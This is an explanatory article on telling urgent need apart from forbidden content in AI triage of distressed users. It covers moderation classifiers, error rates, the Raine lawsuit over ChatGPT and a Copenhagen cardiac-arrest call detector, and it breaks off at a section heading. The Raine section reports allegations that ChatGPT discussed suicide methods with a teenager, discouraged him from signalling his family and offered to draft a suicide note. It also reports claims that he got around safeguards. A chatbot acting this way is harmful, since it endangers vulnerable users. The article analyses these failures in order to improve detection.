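# Detecting urgency versus detecting harm in AI triage of distressed users

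## Harmful content and urgent need as two separate judgements

People in distress write to crisis lines, emergency services, online clinics, forums and chatbots, and software often reads the message before any person does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites a figure of more than 1.2 million people a week.

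Software that handles messages from distressed users tries to detect harm, urgency or both. Harm detection means deciding whether a message falls into a category that a policy forbids or restricts, such as encouragement of self-harm. Urgency detection means deciding how soon the person needs help, whether or not the message breaks any rule. The four messages below show how the two judgements can combine. The top row is invented, and the bottom row comes from *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, in which Crisis Text Line, an American text-message crisis service, describes how it sorts its waiting queue.

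| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | "I'm ending my life tonight. Tell me how." | "Write a poem that makes self-harm sound beautiful." |
| Breaks no rule | "I am walking towards the bridge" | "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" |

A filter for forbidden content would stop both messages in the top row. A refusal is a sufficient response to the poem, but for the person who plans to die tonight, it withholds the instructions without otherwise reducing the danger. The filter would stop neither message in the bottom row. Crisis Text Line's first sorting tool, a keyword list, got both of those messages wrong because the dangerous one contains no alarming word and the other one does.

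### What a policy category describes

A policy category describes text. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for the company's content filter, lists three categories for self-harm: text that promotes or depicts it, text that encourages it or explains how to do it, and text in which the speaker is doing it or intends to. The intent category comes close to describing the person, and a perceptive reader might well put the bridge message there, but it doesn't distinguish between someone who intends to act tonight and someone who intends to act next year.

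For *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) read the published definitions of 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks and found 144 categories clear enough to code. Of these, 104 describe a model's output, 25 describe what a user is trying to do, and 15 describe the user's own condition or the effect on the user. None of the 144 covers harm that another person is doing to the user. One benchmark has a category with "Domestic Harm" in its name, but the definition governs what the model may say on the subject.

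Egal and Taskin add that every classifier they audited produces flags meant to block, filter or refuse, so even a correct detection of someone in danger doesn't direct that person to help. This claim is slightly too strong for OpenAI's filter, whose documentation also suggests routing a request for review. But a reviewer enforcing an application's policy looks for violations, which wouldn't include the walk to the bridge.

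### Severity, urgency and the time left to act

Urgency depends on a person's situation, so the same words can signal different levels of urgency. "I tried to kill myself" is an emergency if it happened ten minutes ago and part of a medical history if it happened in 2019. The clinicians who labelled Reddit posts for *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) therefore marked every crisis as ongoing or past. Of the 484 crisis labels in the test set, 209 concerned the past, and a detector that recognised every topic but ignored time would treat all 209 as current.

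Severity is how bad the outcome would be, as distinct from how soon it may come. Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre (2015), in *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department*, illustrate the difference with two patients. Someone with metastatic cancer is severely ill, while someone whose face is swelling from angioedema, which can close the airway, is an urgent case. On their account, treatment is urgent only if acting quickly can prevent the bad outcome. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, a philosophical paper, notes that stroke became more urgent once modern treatments for it arrived, though arguably no more severe.

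Safari, Mohamed and He (2026), in *Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency*, put this into mathematics for emergency doctors who must choose which possible diagnosis to check first. Their urgency function has four inputs: the spread of outcomes if doctors miss the condition (P), the chance and weight of permanent damage (C), the harm that timely treatment prevents (E), and the number of hours in which the treatment loses half its effect (h). They require urgency to rise as each of the first three gets larger and as h gets shorter. They also require that a ranking on some inputs never flip when the shared values of the others change, and that small changes in the inputs produce small changes in urgency. Given some technical conditions, every such function has the form

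u = φ(T(P) + I(C) + R(E) + S(h))

where φ is an increasing function. For time pressure they propose 1/(1 + h), which is 0.5 for a treatment that loses half its effect in one hour and about 0.02 for one that takes 48 hours. Their axioms part ways with Challen and colleagues in one respect: a worse outcome always raises urgency, even where no treatment exists.

Crisis lines tend to tie urgency to action. The 988 Lifeline, the American national suicide and crisis line, recognises imminent risk when its staff believe a person is very close to taking actions that could lead to suicide. According to its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), the risk must also oblige staff to act at once. The policy does not set a limit in hours, but Crisis Text Line considers a texter at imminent risk if they have thoughts of suicide, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less.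 Imminent risk therefore means danger of serious harm within hours or days, and the exact limit depends on the organisation.

Triage sorts people by how soon they need help when nobody can help them all at once, and some services build time limits into their triage levels. *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* describes the five levels that Dutch out-of-hours clinics use: an ambulance within 15 minutes, a doctor within one, three or 24 hours, or advice by telephone. The response also depends on who can still act. In an example from the 988 guide, a person already standing on a bridge may be at imminent risk while a counsellor can still lower that risk by talking. The guide asks staff to try this before they escalate the case by passing it to emergency services.

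### Counting the errors

Testing a detector requires labels, the answers attached to training or test examples. The source of a label matters a good deal, because a psychiatrist's reading of a single post is a different kind of answer from a record of what later happened to the person. Most detectors give each message a score and flag those that score above a threshold.

Suppose that 10,000 messages arrive and 100 come from people who need help within a day. The base rate, the share of all messages that are true cases, is then 1%. Here is an imaginary detector at two thresholds:

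| Threshold | Urgent, flagged | Urgent, missed | Not urgent, flagged | Not urgent, passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 | 70% | 99% | 41% |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 90 of 100 at the low threshold. Specificity is the share of cases that need no flag and get none, here 9,405 of 9,900. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 of 585. The system under-triaged the ten messages it missed, giving them a lower urgency than they needed, and over-triaged the 495 false alarms, giving them a higher urgency than they needed.

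When triage has more than two levels, these errors vary in size. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) count an emergency as under-triaged even when the chatbot recommends an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, because the person needed one immediately.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A crisis line with three counsellors on duty and one with thirty could sensibly choose different rows of the table. The base rate is harder to address. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or five in 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the low threshold would still produce about 500 false alarms per 10,000 messages, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still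 flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Even a very accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms when crises are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter's sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity was 0.992. If 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of its flags would be correct. If 0.05% were, about 6% would be correct.

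### One question, two answers

Decent evidence supports both sides of the debate over whether urgency detection needs its own training data, evaluation and failure analysis.

On one view, urgency is a separate task and needs a separate system. The best evidence on training data comes from the emergency department. Challen and colleagues built two scores from the same kinds of measurement for patients brought to one English hospital by ambulance. One predicted death within seven days. The other predicted whether a patient had the potential to benefit from urgent treatment, which they inferred largely from who survived after a potentially life-saving intervention. Both scores used level of consciousness, but only the score for death used age, temperature, breathing rate, diastolic blood pressure, oxygen level and respiratory disease, and only the score for benefit used pulse and systolic blood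 pressure. A system that learns from bad outcomes can therefore prioritise the wrong people. The study covers physical illness at a single site, and the benefit score rests on 84 cases, so the exact lists of variables may partly reflect chance.

For text, the comparison by Nelson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the simulated messages, OpenAI's general filter missed 523 of 900 crises, a sensitivity of 0.419, compared with 0.990 for the crisis filter. Some of the gap arises because the crisis filter covers kinds of crisis that the general filter was not designed to detect. On a second set, limited to suicide and self-harm, the gap was much narrower, at 0.882 for the general filter and 0.982 for the crisis filter. Verily's staff also made both the crisis filter and the first test. Still, a company that relied on the general filter to find people in crisis would have missed many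 of them.

Models can also avoid harmful content and still fail to meet an urgent need. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of 25 chatbot models on crisis conversations, found that the median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 46.0% on de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. An evaluation of harmful output alone would have missed most of these failures. Models also miss more crises when users express them indirectly. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four models caught an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis signals and 13.8% of masked ones. That test had only 17 scenarios and the models are now old, but it concludes that crisis routing should follow fixed rules outside the model, which is the purest form of the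 separatist position.

The opposite view is that one capable model with a good rubric, a written definition of each level, can make both judgements. The strongest evidence for this comes from Weilnhammer and colleagues, who gave 15 general-purpose chatbots 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, together with definitions of the levels. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. They put the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. A simple rule for relabelling each chatbot's answers, fitted on one set of messages, improved accuracy on a second set about the same cases without missing more emergencies. If that holds on new cases, these models lack a well-placed threshold, which is far easier to supply than a new training set. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports something similar for three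 models that each checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. They disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, yet their flag rates ranged from 10.7% to 16.2%.

Krishnan and colleagues tested the rubric itself on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of risk. They scored each system by macro F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at each level and averages across levels. OpenAI's filter scored 0.395, the best of four classifiers trained on the posts scored 0.487, and a general model given the psychiatrist's written definitions scored 0.562. Verily's filter is also a general language model with careful instructions.

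This case has weaknesses. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels for the Reddit posts. The top level includes past attempts as well as imminent ones, so the scale measures severity at least as much as time. The 15 chatbots received every relevant fact in a single message, which people in distress seldom provide, yet they correctly judged only 19.6% of the cases at the level that calls for an assessment within a week. Wording can also change the judgement. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), just over half of the scenarios labelled "Medium" in English became "High" after translation.

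Urgency labels seem hard to do without on either view. Weilnhammer and colleagues could find the misplaced thresholds only because each case already had a time limit. The clinicians who rated those cases agreed with one another in just 63% of pairs. The remaining dispute is whether such labels are needed only to test and adjust a general model or also to train one. Some designs fall in between. The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) first looks for a sign of risk, then runs a second check on its nature, context and immediacy before escalating.

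Nine cases bear on this dispute: ChatGPT's self-harm flags, emergency calls in Copenhagen, the queue at Crisis Text Line, the telehealth company Cerebral, the Israeli crisis line Sahar, research tasks built on forum posts, abuse disclosures at Greater Manchester Police, tests of chatbots, and OpenAI's alerts to people outside the company. They are useful to compare because their labels come from different sources and the time available ranges from minutes in a cardiac arrest to much longer in a forum thread. Some systems look for broken rules, some look for people who need help soon, and a few have had to change from one to the other. In each case it matters what the builders trained the system to detect, how they scored it, what consequences its errors had, and what happened after a flag.

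## ChatGPT's self-harm flags and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that the company never stopped a conversation.

### How a policy classifier is built

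A policy classifier is a model built to detect harm, starting from a written policy. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders among the company's prohibited uses, alongside scams and dangerous challenges for minors. OpenAI enforces these rules with human reviewers and with classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

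The policy then divides the ban into categories narrow enough that different readers will apply them the same way. OpenAI's moderation tool scores a message separately on each of its three self-harm categories, so a diary entry about wanting to die would ideally score high for intent and low for instructions.

Next, annotators read examples and use the definitions to mark which categories each one fits. They seldom know who wrote a message or what that person did afterwards.

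During training, the model gives each example a probability p of belonging to a category. The training program compares p with the annotators' label y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and applies a penalty. A common choice is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the annotators said yes and the model gave 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If the model gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training on many examples pushes p towards the probability that an annotator would say yes. A score of 0.9 for intent therefore means, at best, that about nine in ten such texts fit the definition. It does not mean that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide, and it does not indicate when an attempt might happen.

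Finally, the operator sets a threshold and decides what a flag triggers. The software might block the message, pass it to a reviewer, switch to another model or show a helpline number. The same flag can therefore have very different consequences in two products.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version of this process in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Random samples of traffic contain very little self-harm content, so they used the partly trained model to pick messages worth labelling. Their filter had a single self-harm category. Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) was a language model that was given its list of categories in its instructions and classified both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

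In 2024 OpenAI rebuilt its moderation tool on GPT-4o so that it could score images as well as text for self-harm. In October 2025 the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy as input at run time and reason about whether a message violates it. An operator can edit the policy without collecting new training labels. In principle, the policy could define urgency instead of harm, and the same model would then flag messages from people who need help today. But OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on complex risks, which is a point in favour of separate training data.

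Anthropic added a different kind of classifier to its Claude chatbot in late 2025. A small model scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, the app shows a banner with links to crisis services. This partly addresses Egal and Taskin's complaint about classifiers that only block, because the flag leads to help instead of a refusal. However, a novelist writing about suicide would see the same banner as a person in immediate danger.

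### What a self-harm label leaves out

A counsellor deciding how quickly to respond wants to know when the person might harm themselves, whether they have the means, whether anyone is with them and whether the risk is rising. OpenAI's three self-harm categories record none of this, even when the message states it.

Messages often leave these facts out, and the only way to learn whether a friend is in the next room is to ask. A filter can't do that, but the chatbot could. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's rulebook for model behaviour, the Model Spec, required GPT-4o to "assume best intentions" and prohibited it from asking users to clarify their intent. If so, these instructions ruled out the most direct way to measure urgency.

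A change in risk is even harder to detect, because it can't be seen in any single message. If a classifier scores each message separately, someone has to decide how to interpret the sequence of scores.

### What the Raines allege

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and started to confide in it late that autumn. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning. The plaintiffs count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

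Adam also sent photographs. His parents allege that the system recognised injuries from a suicide attempt in March and fresh self-harm wounds on 4 April, and that ChatGPT continued the conversation. On 11 April, a few hours before his mother found him, he uploaded a picture of his preparations, which the moderation tool scored at 0% for self-harm.

According to Adam's parents, the flags triggered no intervention, and the conversations continued. ChatGPT discussed methods, urged Adam not to leave something in view that he hoped would prompt his family to stop him, and offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. Yet it could refuse requests on policy grounds, and had refused Adam's request for a picture of a famous person. The Raines cite this refusal to argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and chose not to.

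The Raines also blame changes in the written policy. They allege that when ChatGPT launched in 2022, it refused requests about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users a space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The Raines see this as a weaker safeguard. It could also be a shift from detecting harm to detecting urgency, since "imminent" refers to time. But ChatGPT would need some way to recognise imminence to follow that rule, and the moderation scores in the complaint don't provide one.

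The Raines attribute those scores to OpenAI's own systems but don't explain, in the paragraphs that set them out, how their lawyers obtained them. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the scores may come from running it later on Adam's saved chats rather than from the company's records. Scores from a later run would show only that OpenAI's technology could have produced the warnings, while live flags would show that OpenAI had them at the time. The Raines also don't specify in those paragraphs how many of the 377 messages Adam wrote and how many came from ChatGPT.

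### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that other people ignored his repeated cries for help. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reported that the company also accused him of misusing the product by using it without parental consent and getting around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

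Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* describes the filing as a general denial, which contests every allegation at once. OpenAI therefore formally disputes the flag counts, but the published accounts of its answer contain no specific challenge to them. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what others post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

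Outside court, OpenAI has acknowledged some general weaknesses in its safeguards without conceding what happened in Adam's conversations. In a blog post on the day the Raines sued, it wrote that the safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI also acknowledged cases where "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing" and confirmed that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

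On 3 February 2026, the judge in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 other lawsuits, over the Raines' objection, and paused all 12 until a coordination trial judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The flag counts remain allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

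### Did the detector work?

The obvious reading of the complaint is that ChatGPT's self-harm detection worked but its response failed. The 377 flags support this reading, as does the allegation that the system recognised injuries in Adam's photographs. If the parents quote the chats fairly, the response did fail badly.

The detector's record is less impressive than the total implies, because it gave a score of 0% to a picture that was probably the most urgent item in the history. Lowering the threshold would not have caught the picture, since a score of zero is below any threshold a company could use. This suggests that existing models, or at least filters of this type, need more than a better threshold.

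The score may have been correct by the tool's standard, because OpenAI's general self-harm category covers content that promotes or depicts acts of self-harm, and a photograph of preparations doesn't necessarily depict an act. A person who knew what Adam had written over the previous months would have interpreted the photograph very differently.

ChatGPT itself apparently understood the picture, since it told Adam in the exchange his parents quote that it knew what he was asking. The chatbot and the moderation tool did different jobs, though the complaint tends to treat them as one system. The chatbot had the context and continued the conversation, while the moderation tool scored content. The Raines describe no step at which either one alerted a person to Adam's situation.

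The plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's claim, in its documentation, that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This figure is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew, because at OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.05%, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. The tool's sensitivity would be far more informative, especially its sensitivity to people in immediate danger.

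Lawyers for other families in the coordinated cases argue instead, in a memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court, that ChatGPT often fails to detect signs of acute distress or to respond to them properly. Both descriptions could be true if ChatGPT detects alarming words but misses danger that shows mainly in context.

OpenAI's defence also contains evidence about urgency. The more than 100 referrals to help that it cites may matter a great deal to the question of legal fault. But if someone returns after dozens of referrals and says that the people he turned to ignored him, another referral of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. The years of suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites to dispute causation would also have been a reason to take the later messages more seriously. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't take this history into account.

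Even a system built to detect urgency might have misjudged Adam's case. In the last conversation, as his parents quote it, ChatGPT recalled that Adam had named 1 August as the date for his suicide. A system that applied Crisis Text Line's 24-hour limit and took that date at face value would have placed him nearly four months outside it. But the photograph pointed to a much shorter time. An urgency detector needs a way to resolve such conflicts, and its builders can tell whether their method works only by testing it on cases whose timing they know.

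The Raines' proposals show how easily detecting urgency can be confused with detecting harm. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they want ChatGPT, among other changes, to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. That would have cut off the advice they allege ChatGPT gave Adam, which is a strong argument for it. But it addresses forbidden content, and by itself would not have brought anyone to help him.

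### Could the scores have shown Adam getting worse?

A rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 is hard to miss if somebody is looking. The trouble is that Adam's use of ChatGPT seems to have grown about as fast. Raine and Raine put it at a few dozen chats a day in January and more than 300 a day by April. If "a few dozen" means 36, the figures look like this:

| | Winter | April |
|---|---|---|
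| Chats per week | about 250 | about 2,100 |
| Flags per week | 2 to 3 | 20 |
| Flags per 100 chats | about 1 | about 1 |

The comparison is rough, because the winter flags date from December and the winter chats from January, but the share of his messages that drew a flag may hardly have changed. It isn't obvious whether the number of flagged messages or their share matters more. Twenty alarming messages in a week are worrying however much else a person writes, and a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may be in trouble even if most of the talk is harmless. But a raw count will single out heavy users.

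The weekly figures at the start and end of the series also don't show how the number of flags changed in between. A steady climb from three flags a week at the beginning of December to 20 by 11 April would add up to a little over 200, well short of 377. The weekly number must have gone far above 20 at some point, or the autumn must have produced many more flags than December did. The published totals don't show whether flags peaked in February and then declined, for example, or surged in the final fortnight.

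A simple running total, of a kind that engineers use to monitor factories, could turn such a series into an alarm. Each week the software adds the new flags and subtracts a fixed allowance, and it never lets the total drop below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + flags − allowance)

With a weekly allowance of five flags and an alarm threshold of 20, a user with three flags a week never triggers the alarm. An imaginary user with 10, 15 and 20 flags in successive weeks reaches totals of 5, 15 and 30, and triggers it in the third week. A novelist who gets 20 flags a week while writing about suicide triggers it in the second week.

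So a running total of per-message scores could probably have alerted a reviewer in February or March to look at this user's chats. It could not have identified the night of 11 April, because a picture that scores zero adds nothing to the total. With a cut-off of 90%, the 23 remaining flags would average less than one a week over seven months, too few to show much of a trend.

Testing an alarm for danger that builds gradually would need labels that track each person over time, such as a clinician's judgement of whether a user was in more danger this week than last. A test set of separate messages can't supply those labels, however large it is. Urgency detection therefore probably needs its own evaluation, even if it can use an existing filter's scores.

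OpenAI was already tracking behaviour over time for other purposes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as saying that its work against scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Those methods might not transfer well to suicide risk, because investigators can study a scam network for weeks, while a person in crisis may have only hours. The Raines allege that OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations for signs of suicide risk. They describe what this analysis "would have revealed", which suggests that nobody ran it on Adam's chats.

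### Context training and safety summaries

By October 2025, OpenAI was routing parts of conversations with signs of acute distress to models it considered better suited to them. It first sent them to reasoning models, which take longer to answer, then switched many to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get a helpful reply sooner. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

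The Raines cite the report that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts requesting self-harm instructions but 73.5% in dialogues of several turns. The two tests used different material, so dialogue length may not explain the whole drop. Both tests also measure harm rather than urgency, because a model passes by avoiding a forbidden answer.

OpenAI's fullest response to the problem of context was *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The company worked with mental health experts to change its policies and training so that ChatGPT would recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously to a request that looks ordinary by itself if the user showed signs of distress an hour earlier.

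OpenAI introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs spread over separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult if a serious concern arises later. Suppose a user describes a recent suicide attempt on Monday and asks for help with a farewell letter on Thursday. Without the note, ChatGPT might assume the letter is for a retiring colleague. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time and doesn't use them to personalise the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

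The company reported these gains in safe responses from its internal tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, which makes the gains hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The company also designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use.

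The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality score matters because a summary that dates a suicide attempt to last year when it happened last night could mislead every later conversation that relies on it, and an average doesn't show how often such errors occur. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary answers worse, but it doesn't show how often the system creates one for someone who was never at risk.

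These changes address a weakness in per-message scoring, and safety summaries could preserve much of what the Raines say ChatGPT ignored. Their stated purpose is still close to harm detection. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent from context so that it can refuse the request, calm the situation and guide the user towards support. A response that does this counts as safe in the company's tests regardless of when, or whether, the person reaches help. Contact with another person depends on separate features, such as alerts to parents and the Trusted Contact scheme for adults.

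## Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service and the Danish company Corti tested software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. They tried it first on a year of recorded calls and then in a randomised trial with working dispatchers.

### How dispatchers sort calls

A dispatcher has to decide what help to send, and how fast, without seeing the patient. In a scripted system, the call-taker reads fixed questions and the answers determine a priority code. In criteria-based dispatch, which Copenhagen uses, nurses and paramedics question the caller more freely and compare the answers with written criteria. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence review by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), found that both kinds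 of protocol open with nearly the same two questions, whether the patient is conscious and whether the patient is breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher should assume a cardiac arrest.

The priority code determines the response. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Swedish regions where priority 1 means an ambulance with lights and sirens and priority 2 means one without them. Dispatch nurses there refer the remaining callers to other kinds of care.

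The American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma set the best-known error targets, 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. These targets are for the care of injured people before they reach hospital, and *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports that no such consensus exists for dispatch. The centre in that study had 4.6% under-triage and 78% over-triage, so it would meet the first trauma target but far exceed the second.

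The targets allow more over-triage than under-triage because sending an unnecessary ambulance usually does less harm than failing to send a needed one. But sending too many ambulances doesn't guarantee that the right patients get them. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, cites a helicopter service with both 44% over-triage and 20% under-triage.

Changing the questions can also reduce missed arrests while increasing false alarms. ILCOR describes a theoretical study of unconscious patients in which the usual two questions identified 90% of cardiac arrests. Dropping the question about breathing would have identified all of them but tripled the number of other unconscious patients whom dispatchers wrongly treated as being in arrest.

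### The cost of delay

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which consists mainly of chest compressions, keeps some blood moving until a crew can restart the heart. *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors* gives a common estimate that the probability of survival falls by 10% for each minute without CPR. Professional rescuers seldom arrive in under ten minutes, so the caller usually has to start CPR, and many callers need a dispatcher to tell them to. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* therefore sets a minimum standard that the median time from the start of the call to recognition of the cardiac arrest should be under 90 seconds.

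In *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest*, 17.5% of patients were alive after 30 days when a bystander saw the arrest and gave CPR, compared with 5.0% when a bystander saw it but nobody gave CPR. When an ambulance crew witnessed the arrest, 27.3% survived. The groups differed in other ways, but large gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics and response time.

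A slightly less reliable answer can be worth more if it comes sooner. Suppose that 30% of patients would survive if compressions began the moment the dispatcher picked up, and that each minute of delay removes a tenth of the remaining chance:

survival = 30% × 0.9^m

where m is the number of minutes without CPR. Suppose also that compressions start one minute after recognition, and that a patient whose arrest goes unrecognised gets no CPR until the ambulance arrives at ten minutes. Three imaginary detectors would then produce these results:

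| Detector | Compressions begin, if recognised | Survivors per 1,000 arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 60 seconds, misses none | 2 minutes | 243 |
| Answers at 30 seconds, misses 5% | 1.5 minutes | 249 |
| Answers at 30 seconds, misses 10% | 1.5 minutes | 241 |

The faster detector saves more people as long as it misses fewer than about 9% of arrests. Ranking the detectors by sensitivity alone would put the slower one first. The example leaves out false alarms and assumes that CPR stops the decline, when CPR only slows it. It also assumes that an early miss is final, but real software can keep listening and change its answer, so an early guess is less risky than it appears in the table.

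### The detector on recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, collected the calls for every emergency incident that Copenhagen's dispatch centre handled in 2014. They left out arrests that happened in front of the ambulance crew and those where someone had started CPR before calling. After exclusions, they had 108,607 calls, of which 918 (0.8%) concerned a cardiac arrest.

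Corti's software turned the audio into text and classified the text as arrest or no arrest. It learned from recordings that the researchers had labelled using the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. To avoid testing the software on calls it had learned from, they split the recordings into parts and rotated which part they held back for testing.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
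| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Slowest quarter took at least | 72 seconds | 99 seconds |

The software found 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, while the dispatchers found only ten that the software missed. The software also raised about 2,900 false alarms in the year. The dispatchers' own false alarms are harder to count, because the researchers had to search the dispatch logs for words such as "lifeless" to find them.

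The 84.1% may also overstate how well the software recognises cardiac arrest. It classified each call at the end of the recording, by which point a dispatcher who had recognised an arrest would often have explained chest compressions, revealing the answer. The software identified 655 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers recognised, but only 117 of the 253 they missed. Part of that difference is surely because some calls are hard for anyone to interpret. The times to recognition are more reassuring, since software that relied only on the dispatchers' instructions would not usually have been faster than the dispatchers.

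Agonal breathing is gasping or snoring that can continue after the heart has stopped. ILCOR estimates that it occurs in 30–60% of arrests, and callers often describe it as normal breathing. The software learned from calls containing the same misleading descriptions. In a later analysis that ILCOR summarises, callers had reported normal breathing in 28% of the arrests the Copenhagen software missed and described a different condition in 31%, while language barriers affected 23%.

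A Swedish detector shows more clearly why evaluations should measure how quickly arrests are recognised. According to ILCOR, the software eventually recognised 86% of 851 arrests and dispatchers recognised 84%, but within the first 60 seconds the software had recognised 36% and the dispatchers 25%. Comparing only the results at the end of the call would have missed most of the software's advantage.

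### The randomised trial

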